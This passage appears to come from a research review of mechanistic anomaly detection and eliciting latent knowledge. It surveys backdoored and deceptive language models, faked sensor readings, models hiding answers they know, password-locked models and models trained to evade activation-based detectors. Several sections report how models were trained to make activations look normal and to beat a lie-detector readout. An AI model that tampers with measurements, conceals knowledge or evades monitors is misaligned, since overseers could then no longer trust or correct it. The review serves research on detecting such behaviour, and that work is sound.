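Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 branches and the backdoor affects at most one input in $10^{15}$. A branch with $k$ checks receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all inputs, so fewer than one random input in 1,000 reaches a branch with 20 or more checks. The original and backdoored trees differ on every input that follows the same branch as the trigger in both trees. These inputs are rare enough only if the two branches have at least 50 checks between them. The original branch almost always has fewer than 20, so the backdoored one must have more than 30. A defender who flags branches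 with 20 or more checks will be right over 99.9% of the time.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its output. They warn that other functions may need a more sophisticated defence. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, the trigger, but can be written so that every step looks ordinary, because each possible pattern of values at a step occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs. In a logically equivalent version with 30 inputs, one part is active on the trigger but on only about one random input in 500 million. A detector that checked each step separately could catch the backdoor in this second version but would miss it in the first.

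The game is meant as an analogy for deceptive alignment, with $f$ as a cooperative model and $f^*$ as one that behaves well except on rare inputs. The researchers point out that a deceptive model need not work with a randomly chosen trigger. They also find defences based on learning unsatisfying, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. But developers can observe the whole training process. In the circuit construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily find the trigger.

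The paper also describes concurrent work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, in which the defender has to produce a label instead of flagging the input. The label must be accurate on average, and the defender can use only the outputs of a model that may contain a backdoor. Goldwasser et al. found efficient ways to do this for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial.

### Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

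In the theorem about circuits, an attacker deliberately hides the trigger. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center considers whether two mechanisms could be impossible to tell apart efficiently even if nobody had tried to hide them.

The Center's best candidate is the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$, and $n$ passes if dividing $a^n$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of $a$. Every prime passes, but the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime, also pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561, or $3 \times 11 \times 17$, which passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560.

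Passing the test is like a forecast that the camera will show a diamond. A prime is like a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number is like a faked picture. If someone used an AI to search for a number that passes the test and has another property that is rare among primes, the search might return a Carmichael number.

Better tests can tell them apart. The Rabin–Miller test also looks at square roots of 1, keeping only remainders after division by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the only such roots are 1 and −1. For 561, the test with $a = 2$ finds that 67 is another root, since $67^2 = 4{,}489$ is one more than a multiple of 561, so 561 can't be prime. But the Center knows of no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one. A training process might find something like the Fermat test and never find the test that exposes its mistakes.

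The Center's post gives no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms without a known efficient way to distinguish them. It still puts the chance at only about 20% that a formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. This would be a striking claim about every possible circuit, and counterexamples are hard to judge without a definition of "distinct". The backdoor theorem doesn't settle the question, because for any one backdoored circuit, a short program can distinguish the two mechanisms by comparing the input with the trigger. Finding that program is difficult without being told the trigger.

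If some mechanisms are indistinguishable, eliciting latent knowledge fails as well, so anomaly detection gives up nothing relative to it. Rewarding honest answers can't produce an honest reporter if no efficient algorithm can work out the answer. The predictor might forecast a convincing picture without "knowing", in any useful sense, whether the diamond was there.

The Center suggests three fallbacks. Developers could make tampering harder than doing the job properly. They could make accidental tampering very unlikely, then look for signs that the system choosing the actions was trying to tamper. Or they could define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, and check that their AI meets that definition.

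Safe distillation is a simpler problem from the Center that uses a slow trusted model as the standard and doesn't require a definition of "distinct". It resembles the backdoor game, with the trusted model as $f$ and the fast, untrusted model as $f^*$. But the detector can take no longer than the fast model, so training a series of replacements would be too slow, while the check on decision trees is fast enough.

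Matolcsi's example of a chess network and an exhaustive search shows how far this is from a general method. A long branch is easy to recognise in a decision tree, but nobody knows what feature of the network would reveal a deliberately bad move. The example doesn't rule out such a feature, since the network was trained to choose the same moves as the search, and its internal state might contain enough information to predict what the search would do.

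### Faulty readings and real changes

A flag would be more useful if it showed whether the sensor or the world had changed. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, separate these possibilities by giving each variable a true state, $X_j^*$, and a recorded value, $X_j$. Normally,

$$X_j^* = f_j(\text{causes of } X_j^*,\ \text{noise}), \qquad X_j = X_j^*.$$

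A measurement anomaly replaces only the recorded value, while a mechanistic anomaly replaces the true state and so can also affect everything that depends on that state. "Mechanism" here means a process in the world, not the way an AI model computes its output.

In an industrial plant, for example, a pump's speed might determine the pressure in a pipe, which determines the flow. Suppose the recorded pressure is too low for the pump's speed. If the flow has fallen to match, the pressure has probably changed. If the flow is normal for the pump's speed, the pressure gauge is probably wrong. For the pressure to be low while the flow stayed normal, two processes would have to fail at once, and the method ranks explanations with fewer failures higher.

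The method can't make this distinction for a variable that affects nothing else. If the pressure had no further effects, and both types of anomaly produced the same spread of values, a faulty gauge and a real drop would look identical. For variables with further effects, Suhr and colleagues prove that the rates of the two types are identifiable, except for a negligible set of model parameters. They assume that

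- the causal graph and the normal distribution are known, and there are no hidden common causes;
- each variable is a polynomial function of its causes plus Gaussian noise; and
- anomalies occur independently, and their replacement values follow Gaussian distributions that are the same for both types.

The theorem concerns how often each type of anomaly occurs. Even the best possible classifier can mislabel individual cases, because an extreme but normal value may look like an anomaly.

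Under these conditions, the method can indicate some of what a bare flag leaves out, including which variable is responsible and whether its recorded value can be trusted. In the vault, this would help separate a new defence, which changes the world but leaves the readings accurate, from tampering, which makes them false. The practical algorithm also doesn't need a separate trusted set, because it looks for anomalies within a dataset that is mostly normal.

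A thief is harder to handle than a broken gauge because a thief can cause several failures at once. Suppose someone steals the diamond and fakes the camera's picture, but the pressure plate under the diamond registers that it is gone. The theft and the faked picture are two anomalies, while a faulty plate would be only one. If each anomaly has an independent chance of one in 1,000, the method will assign the faulty plate about 1,000 times the probability of the true explanation. If the thief also fakes the plate's reading, nothing looks abnormal.

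The method also needs a causal graph with a variable for the diamond. For a power plant, engineers can draw one from what they know about pumps and pipes. For the vault, someone would have to find which of the predictor's internal variables represent the diamond, which is much of what a reporter has to learn.

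## Experiments on flagging

To score a detector, researchers need to know which outputs came from an abnormal mechanism. Most make sure they know by training a second mechanism into a model themselves.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models so that they made systematic errors when a question contained the name "Bob" and answered as accurately as they could when it contained "Alice". The first version of the paper covered only mathematics, and a later one added subjects such as capital cities and the populations of towns.

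Bob's answers are sometimes right. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the experiment, reports in its *MAD research update* that the models always use the same fallible method for him. Suppose, for example, that the method is to add numbers without carrying. It gives the correct answer of 46 for 12 + 34, but it gives 32 instead of 42 for 17 + 25.

The researchers tried both approaches on the same models. To get answers, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output) and predict whether a statement is true. The best probe in the later version compared the activations for two copies of a question with opposite answers attached. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between contexts where the model answers truthfully and contexts where it doesn't, and 75% for questions harder than those in its training data.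 For example, if the model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.95 for Alice and 0.55 for Bob, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.91 on Bob's questions, and one that recovered 75% would score about 0.85.

The anomaly detector flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95, and above 0.99 in the earlier, mathematics-only version. These scores don't show that flagging worked better than probing, because the detector had to tell Bob's cases from Alice's, while the probe had to tell true statements from false ones.

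Suppose an overseer has 1,000 yes-or-no questions for Bob, whose method gets 600 of them right. A perfect detector flags all 1,000 answers. The overseer can discard them and lose 600 correct answers, keep them and accept 400 errors, or reverse them all and have 600 errors. A perfect probe would supply 1,000 correct answers. The overseer does learn from the flags that the model has a second way of answering, and may want to investigate it. The detector also needs only normal cases to learn from, while the probe needs questions with known answers.

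### Faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four sets of test cases that are closer to the vault. Each case has several measurements, which may be used for detection, and a true outcome, which the detection methods never receive. In a post titled *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers wrote that their best guess was that finding out whether an AI knows of measurement tampering was "the most important and tractable class of ELK problems".

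In the trusted cases, the measurements always match the outcome. The other cases include "real positives", where every measurement is good and so is the outcome, and "fake positives", where every measurement is good but the outcome is bad. Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one.

| Test cases | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
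|---|---|---|
| Short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed description | The robber takes the diamond, but a hard rock remains and altered code fakes the other two readings |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The AI forges a bank website and transaction records |
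| Texts edited according to a list of conditions | Whether the text now contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Other edits happen to add all three |
| Computer functions with test cases | Whether the function passes each test | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

One of the methods comes close to anomaly detection: it trains a "dirtiness" probe to separate trusted positives from all other positives. Real and fake positives may both differ from the trusted ones, so the method works only if the fakes differ more. Another probe is trained to detect evidence of tampering using cases where the measurements contradict one another. This is similar to looking for half-finished tampering, except that the contradictions are already in the data, so nobody has to delete parts of a plan.

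Both probes beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, the stories and the edited texts. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best, but it fell far short of a probe trained on the true outcomes, which was nearly perfect. No method closed much of the gap on the computer functions, where the two-billion-parameter model also struggled to predict the measurements.

An approach that looks for signs of tampering can do better than one that tries to learn the outcome directly. The direct approach is to train a probe on the trusted cases and hope that it generalises, which is roughly how one would train a reporter. On the stories, this gave AUROCs well below 0.5, so the probe tended to rate fake successes above real ones. Roger and colleagues concluded that some feature separating real from fake positives ran opposite to what the probe had learned on the trusted cases.

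The diamond test leaves out the cases that would best separate a flag from an answer. For evaluation, Roger and colleagues removed programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one sensor reading would have been good even without it. These made up half of the data they generated. Removing them was sensible because a diamond detector and a tampering detector can each remove an AI's incentive to tamper. But a good score on the remaining programs can't show whether a method has learned to detect the diamond or the tampering. An owner choosing among plans would want to know, since a diamond detector would accept a safe plan that also interferes with a sensor, while a tampering detector would reject it.

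### Easy cases for training, hard cases for testing

In the first quirky models, a detector could do well just by flagging prompts that didn't mention Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 names to trigger Alice's behaviour and 16 to trigger Bob's. The trusted cases used four of the Alice-type names, with questions from the easiest quarter. The test cases used twelve other names of each type, with questions from the hardest quarter. On Mistral 7B, one of the two models studied, the extra names didn't make detection easier on any task except modular addition, and they often made it much harder.

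Their simplest detector measures how far a case's activations are from those of the trusted cases. If $a$ is the list of activations, $\mu$ their average over the trusted set and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$\text{distance}(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (a-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matters because a combination of values can be odd even when each value alone is ordinary. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A case where both equal 1 is at a distance of about 1.0, while a case where one is 1 and the other is −1 is at about 4.5.

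Averaged across tasks, this detector had an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Given one Bob-like case and one Alice-like case, it would pick out the right one about 82% of the time on Mistral and about 74% on Llama. Scores differed widely between tasks. The next table gives the mean and best scores among the online detectors, which learn from trusted cases alone.

| Task | Mean, Mistral | Mean, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
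|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
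| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Detection of arithmetic anomalies was close to perfect with the right detector. On several other tasks, detection was near chance, and Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. The "best" columns also overstate how well detection would work in practice, because an overseer wouldn't know in advance which detector to choose.

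Some of the low scores are poor evidence about detection, because Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hard questions about hemispheres, implication and science, so there was no second mechanism to find. The average of 0.741 still matches the mean of the distance detector's scores on all ten tasks, including these three. Without them it would be 0.857. Llama's lower average is therefore weak evidence that anomalies are harder to detect in more capable models, a possibility that Johnston and colleagues thought deserved more experiments.

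The science and population questions had another fault. Nearly all the easy science questions had the correct answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones had "false", so even the normal test cases were very different from the trusted set. The population questions had a similar reversal. Sentiment is the clearest failure, because Llama did learn Bob's behaviour there and the detectors still performed poorly.

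Using several detectors at once may add less protection than it appears to. On Mistral, the distance detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each case with its nearest neighbours. On Llama, the correlation was 0.99 with a detector that counts internal features absent from the trusted set. Detectors that estimated how parts of the model affected its answer were less similar, with a correlation of about 0.60 in one comparison. Simply combining the two types of information didn't improve the results.

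Access to the test cases helped more. Offline detectors receive the unlabelled test cases as well as the trusted cases, so they can look for directions in which the new activations vary unusually. One such method raised the average to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This agrees with Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, in which a learner needs the test cases before deciding where to abstain. The online setting is closer to having to catch the first bad case, while Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to improving a detector gradually as bad cases accumulate.

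### Flags on correct answers

Johnston and colleagues also split the test cases by whether Bob's answer matched Alice's. Alice's answers are correct, so a match means Bob's method happened to get the question right.

| Detector | Average AUROC where the answers match | Average AUROC where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, Mistral | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Distance, Llama | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Best offline method, Mistral | 0.926 | 0.964 |
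| Offline method, Llama | 0.806 | 0.766 |

The distance detector on Mistral did slightly better at separating Alice's cases from Bob's when both are right (0.828 against 0.790). It couldn't have separated those cases if it were responding to wrong answers, so a flag from this detector doesn't show that the answer is wrong. The difference is too small to suggest that correct answers make anomalies easier to find, particularly since the offline method on Mistral has the opposite pattern.

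This is a success by the standards of mechanistic anomaly detection, because the detector is meant to respond to Bob's method, not its results. Christiano similarly wanted a detector to flag cases where a language model says "yes" for a new but valid reason. This is also the clearest experimental example of how flagging an anomaly differs from answering a question.

### Using trusted cases to account for an output

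Activations can look normal even when the model is doing something new. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead ask how well trusted cases can account for the model's behavior on a new case. Their method has four steps.

1. Record the answer that the model gives to each trusted case and to the new case.
2. Make hundreds or thousands of small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to their original values.
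3. After each change, measure the loss on every case, which is higher when the original answer has become less likely.
4. Compare the rises and falls in loss on the new case with those on the trusted cases. A low correlation leads to a flag.

With the basic version, if $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted cases and $\ell_x$ is the series of losses for case $x$, the score is the average correlation:

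$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}(\ell_{z_i}, \ell_x).$$

The method assumes that two cases handled by the same part of the model will suffer from the same damage. The example below uses invented losses, given as differences from their average.

| Change to the weights | Trusted case | New case, same mechanism | New case, different mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | +3 | +1 |
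| Second | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Third | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Fourth | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| **Correlation with the trusted case** | | 0.98 | 0 |

This is a practical counterpart to Christiano's question about how much of an output the normal reasons explain. It doesn't require a human-readable explanation, but correlation is only a proxy for a shared mechanism. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to depend on directions in which the weights can change without affecting normal performance, since otherwise it would damage that performance and somebody would notice. In a small image network, they found that the backdoor was spread across many more of these directions than normal processing was. Their mathematical account uses an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real neural networks, so they present it as intuition.

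They first tested the method on image classifiers with backdoors, where a hidden pattern in a picture makes the model choose the attacker's label. Across seven attacks and four datasets, its average rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The rating is

$$\frac{\text{reduction in attack success} - \text{loss of accuracy on clean images} + 1}{2},$$

where neither change can count as negative. Doing nothing earns 0.5. A defence that cut attack success from 100% to 10%, and cost four percentage points of accuracy by rejecting clean images, would earn 0.93. For detectors that produce a score, the researchers chose whichever threshold gave the highest rating. This puts the detectors on an equal footing, but nobody could choose a threshold that way in deployment without knowing which images carried the trigger.

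These ratings are for models trained with the backdoor in 5% of their data. When it was in 0.1% of the data, the best online version scored only 0.63, and the strongest competitor scored 0.59. Some of this drop may come from the rating itself, because there is little to prevent when a backdoor seldom works.

On language models, the new method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. The simplest backdoor made the model express hatred when a prompt contained a deployment tag, and older detectors also did well once the model had learned it thoroughly. A subtler backdoor had the same effect when a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new method scored 0.982 on this backdoor, compared with 0.554 for the distance detector and 0.761 for the best of the others. In another test, the researchers trained a model to make its activations look normal to a distance detector, whose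 score fell to 0.660. That training didn't target the new method, which scored 1.000.

The method took about 12 seconds per case on a model with two billion parameters, compared with a tenth of a second for the older detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first, then checking the cases it flags with their method.

### Unfamiliar inputs and different kinds of anomaly

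Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested whether a modified version of their method could detect pictures from outside the training data. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the online version had an AUROC of 0.865 for new types of picture similar to those in CIFAR-10 and 0.904 for very different ones. The best rival online method had AUROCs of 0.906 and 0.930.

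The researchers count high scores here as successes. For the owner of the vault, though, high scores suggest that the detector would often flag inputs that are merely unfamiliar. Still, the result doesn't show whether the detector makes the mistake Xu wanted to avoid, which is flagging a model that uses its ordinary algorithm to add unusually large numbers. A classifier of animals and vehicles has no correct answer for a photograph of a house number, so it may well process the photograph abnormally.

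Johnston and colleagues come closer to Xu's example, because their hard Alice-like questions are new to the detector while the model should still answer them in its normal way. But a high AUROC doesn't rule out false alarms on these benign questions, because AUROC doesn't depend on where the overseer sets the threshold for flagging. Suppose the easy trusted questions have anomaly scores between 1 and 2, the hard Alice-like ones between 5 and 6, and the hard Bob-like ones between 8 and 9. The AUROC is a perfect 1, since every Bob-like question scores higher than every Alice-like one. Yet an overseer who has only the trusted questions might set the threshold at 2, which would flag every hard question, including all the Alice-like ones.

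Sorting the flags into groups could reduce that burden. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained two backdoors into one language model, each with its own tag and response. They then compared every case with every other and drew a map in which cases with similar losses appear close together. Each backdoor's cases formed a cluster separate from the other's and from normal responses. On an image model, most cases clustered by the model's label. Within those clusters, pictures altered to fool the model formed separate groups from clean ones, and unfamiliar pictures were even further away. Pictures with the backdoor trigger were also separate from clean pictures of the attacker's chosen class.

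Clustering the flagged cases would make Xu's inspection loop more practical. An overseer with 1,000 flags in ten clusters could examine a few cases from each instead of all of them. But the clusters don't come with descriptions, so someone still has to work out whether each one's mechanism is harmless. The method also needs enough flagged cases to form clusters. And the two responses in the language-model test were distinctive, which makes them easier to separate than a new defence and a new form of tampering that lead to the same camera picture.

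### A trusted set with backdoors in it

In the main experiments, the researchers knew that their trusted sets were clean. Roger and colleagues wrote the easy programs so that tampering could not occur, and Johnston and colleagues used only Alice-like cases. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested a contaminated trusted set on an image classifier with one backdoor. They mixed in pictures containing a trigger and measured the AUROC again.

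| Trusted set | Average over all trusted pictures | Average within the best-matching class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

The performance falls gradually, whereas Christiano's rule would stop catching tampering once tampering made up more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the trusted set. The gradual fall makes sense for the first column, because a few contaminated pictures can't raise the average correlation by much. Contamination may do more damage in the second column, because it may be concentrated in one group. The trigger makes the model assign every contaminated picture to the same class, so if pictures are grouped by assigned class, 125 contaminated pictures in a trusted set of 2,500 would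 make up about a third of their group.

The same averaging could also cause false alarms. If a backdoor that accounts for 5% of the trusted set still looks abnormal, a harmless mechanism with the same share may too. The vault's owner might include dozens of examples of an unusual defence and still have it flagged. The tests don't cover this, but $\varepsilon$ creates the same conflict between tolerating contamination and recognising rare defences.

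The result for the different trigger is only weakly reassuring. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say the contaminated pictures engaged a different mechanism. But that trigger, a slight warping of the image, came from a different attack than the one used in this model's training. The model may have processed those pictures as slightly distorted ordinary ones, in which case they hardly contaminated the trusted set. A stronger test would use a model with two working backdoors, put examples of one in the trusted set and check whether the detector still caught the other.

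### What planted backdoors can show

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because researchers can't reliably obtain models that reason deceptively without being trained to. Planted backdoors can show whether a detector can find a separate mechanism, and they can also expose the detector's weaknesses. For example, the distance detector performed almost at chance on the software-engineer backdoor, even though nobody had designed that backdoor to evade detection through activations.

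A high score is harder to interpret. Backdoor training repeatedly pairs one cue with one response, which may produce an unusually separate mechanism. An AI like Filan's, which has been waiting all along for a chance to take over, may not have such a separate mechanism.

Experiments already show that results may not carry over from one artificial anomaly to another. Johnston and colleagues adapted a probe that had worked well on "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor that other researchers had built to study deception. They trained their version to recognise common misconceptions, which they thought would suit Bob's faulty methods better. It averaged only 0.642 on Mistral, substantially worse than the original probe on sleeper agents. Bob's errors come from a bad rule and not from an intention to deceive, so they are no closer to natural deception than a backdoor is.

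Real misbehaviour would probably also be much rarer than in these tests. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and backdoored prompts for their language models, and they suggest that a user might set the threshold to flag, say, 5% of trusted cases. Suppose a detector with that threshold catches 95% of deceptive outputs, and one output in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million outputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag 49,995 honest ones, so about one flag in 500 would be correct. An inspector would immediately recognise a sudden declaration of hatred, but might miss a deceptive answer written to look like the honest ones.

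## Experiments on reading out the answer

The limits of a flag matter most if developers could get an answer instead. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to find truth in a language model's activations without any labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. It turns each question into a contradictory pair, such as "Is this claim true? Yes" and "Is this claim true? No". A probe reads the activations for both and gives each a probability of being correct, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises

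$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term of the loss is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. A probe that gives both versions 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025. On ten datasets, the method did better than asking the model directly.

Nothing in the formula refers to truth, though. If each prompt mentions a character's opinion, a probe that gives 1 to the version the character agrees with and 0 to the other has zero loss, just like a perfect truth probe. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method can pick up a character's opinion, or the presence of irrelevant words, instead of the truth.

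Canavan and colleagues found the same weakness in a wider range of methods, including probes trained on easy questions with known answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. When a character in the prompt agreed with a solution chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. In another test, they asked the model whether public statements were factually correct, but the answers from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

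### Censored models

Researchers usually have to train a model to hide something before they can test whether a method recovers it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models that Chinese developers had already trained to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often make false claims about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly, which is evidence that they still have the knowledge.

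The main experiments used Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 subjects, selected the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, and kept 90 for the final test. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include, and another model checked those facts.

Over ten ordinary responses to each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it revealed 73%. These examples didn't contain the facts, so the model must have learned them before fine-tuning. It may still have been withholding the other 27%, or it may never have learned them.

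Two simpler techniques also worked well. One put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. The other had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. Both greatly improved the honesty of three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no technique eliminated false answers.

Some of these techniques may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by finding the truth. Filling the prompt with random chat examples made answers more honest, and so did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. Such disruption is still useful to an overseer, but it is less promising for a model whose false answers are harder to disrupt.

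Casademunt and colleagues also tried to detect false answers without replacing them. When the prompt presented a censored model's own answers as another model's work, the censored model classified them almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini did. When the researchers instead asked the smaller model whether its last answer was inaccurate, it reported an inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

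### Knowledge lost at the last step

Some knowledge that looks hidden is easy to recover without examining the model's activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems, each with premises and a proposed conclusion. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half contained an error. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a probe trained on problems with different logical structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

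The model chooses its answer by comparing a score for "yes" with a score for "no". The difference between them is the margin:

$$m = \text{score}(\text{yes}) - \text{score}(\text{no}).$$

The model answers "yes" whenever the margin $m$ is above 0. The margin was above 0 for all 1,200 conclusions, but it was generally higher for valid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 5 and an invalid one has a margin of 2. The model accepts both, but a threshold of 2.93, the average the researchers fitted, would separate them. Changing only the threshold raised accuracy to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly by shifting the margins so that 0 became a good threshold.

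| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of written answers** | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| **Accuracy with a fitted threshold** | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| **AUROC of the margin** | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| **AUROC of the probe** | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no". For both models, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's. The probe was still right on 63% of the 82 problems that the middle model got wrong, so it could correct some mistakes.

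Part of the probe's success came from how the conclusions were worded. Even without the premises, it had an AUROC of 0.817, because many invalid conclusions sounded less plausible. When an invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one but swapped their roles, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The probe could therefore detect a real logical judgement, but to a lesser extent than the overall score suggests.

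A readout can't supply an answer that the model never worked out. The researchers also tested a task where this was probably the case, describing an ant's moves on a grid and asking whether the ant would end at a given position. On longer paths, the smallest model's margin had an AUROC of 0.538, and the probe's was only 0.581.

Villuri and colleagues are sceptical of many earlier claims that models know more than they show. When they asked models to write conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Their evidence comes from artificial English problems and models of at most eight billion parameters, and it covers models that answer badly but not models that try to mislead.

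### A lie detector test

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) studied models that withhold answers they know. The method adapts a forensic test in which an investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives, then looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

For a language model, the alternatives are the options in a multiple-choice question. Let $x_{q,j}$ be the activations at the end of option $j$ in question $q$. Using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto calculates the average difference between the correct option, $c$, and the wrong ones:

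$$w = \text{average over } q \text{ of } \left(x_{q,c} - \text{average of the wrong } x_{q,j}\right).$$

On a new question, the readout picks the option whose activations point furthest in the direction $w$. Ten questions with known answers were enough for it to pick the right option about 82% of the time in one model.

When Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers, the readout found the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it was right 28% to 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The next table shows results for other versions of Gemma 2 9B.

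| What happened to the model | Readout accuracy on known questions | Accuracy on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dingeto trained it to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Other researchers locked its ability behind a password | 93% | about 30% |
| Other researchers disrupted its processing of dangerous questions | 90% | about 30% |
| Dingeto used "unlearning" to remove the knowledge | 39% | 35% |

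"Known" in the last row means known before unlearning. The readout can therefore help distinguish an answer that a model is hiding from one that training has removed. It can't distinguish removed knowledge from knowledge the model never had, and Dingeto leaves open the possibility that further training could restore what unlearning removed.

An overseer who saw only a wrong answer wouldn't know whether the model was hiding a better one. A detector that used activations to find this out had an AUROC of 0.718 on the model Dingeto had trained, compared with 0.645 for a method that examined only outputs. On the password-locked model, the scores were 0.892 and 0.845. On the disrupted model, the output-only method did slightly better. Activations helped most when a model gave its wrong answers confidently.

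The readout also needs a list of possible answers. In the vault, it could choose "a screen is covering the camera" only if somebody had included that option. For questions without options, Dingeto built a list from the model's own answers, including some given when it wasn't hiding anything. With a model trained to conceal answers, the readout picked the correct one 74% of the time, but a method that used only the text was right 68% of the time. Dingeto also trained a model to evade the readout. This lowered the readout's accuracy to 34%, close to its accuracy on questions the model didn't know the answer to, but the model could still answer the questions.

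### Putting internal states into words

A reporter should be able to answer any question about what a model knows, not just choose from a list. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) come closer by training language models to take another model's activations and a question in ordinary English, and to reply in words. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's instructions and requests to predict nearby text.

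One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. It identified a model's secret instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. This is progress toward a general reporter, but the oracle still missed the secret word about four times in five.

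*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that needs no question. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

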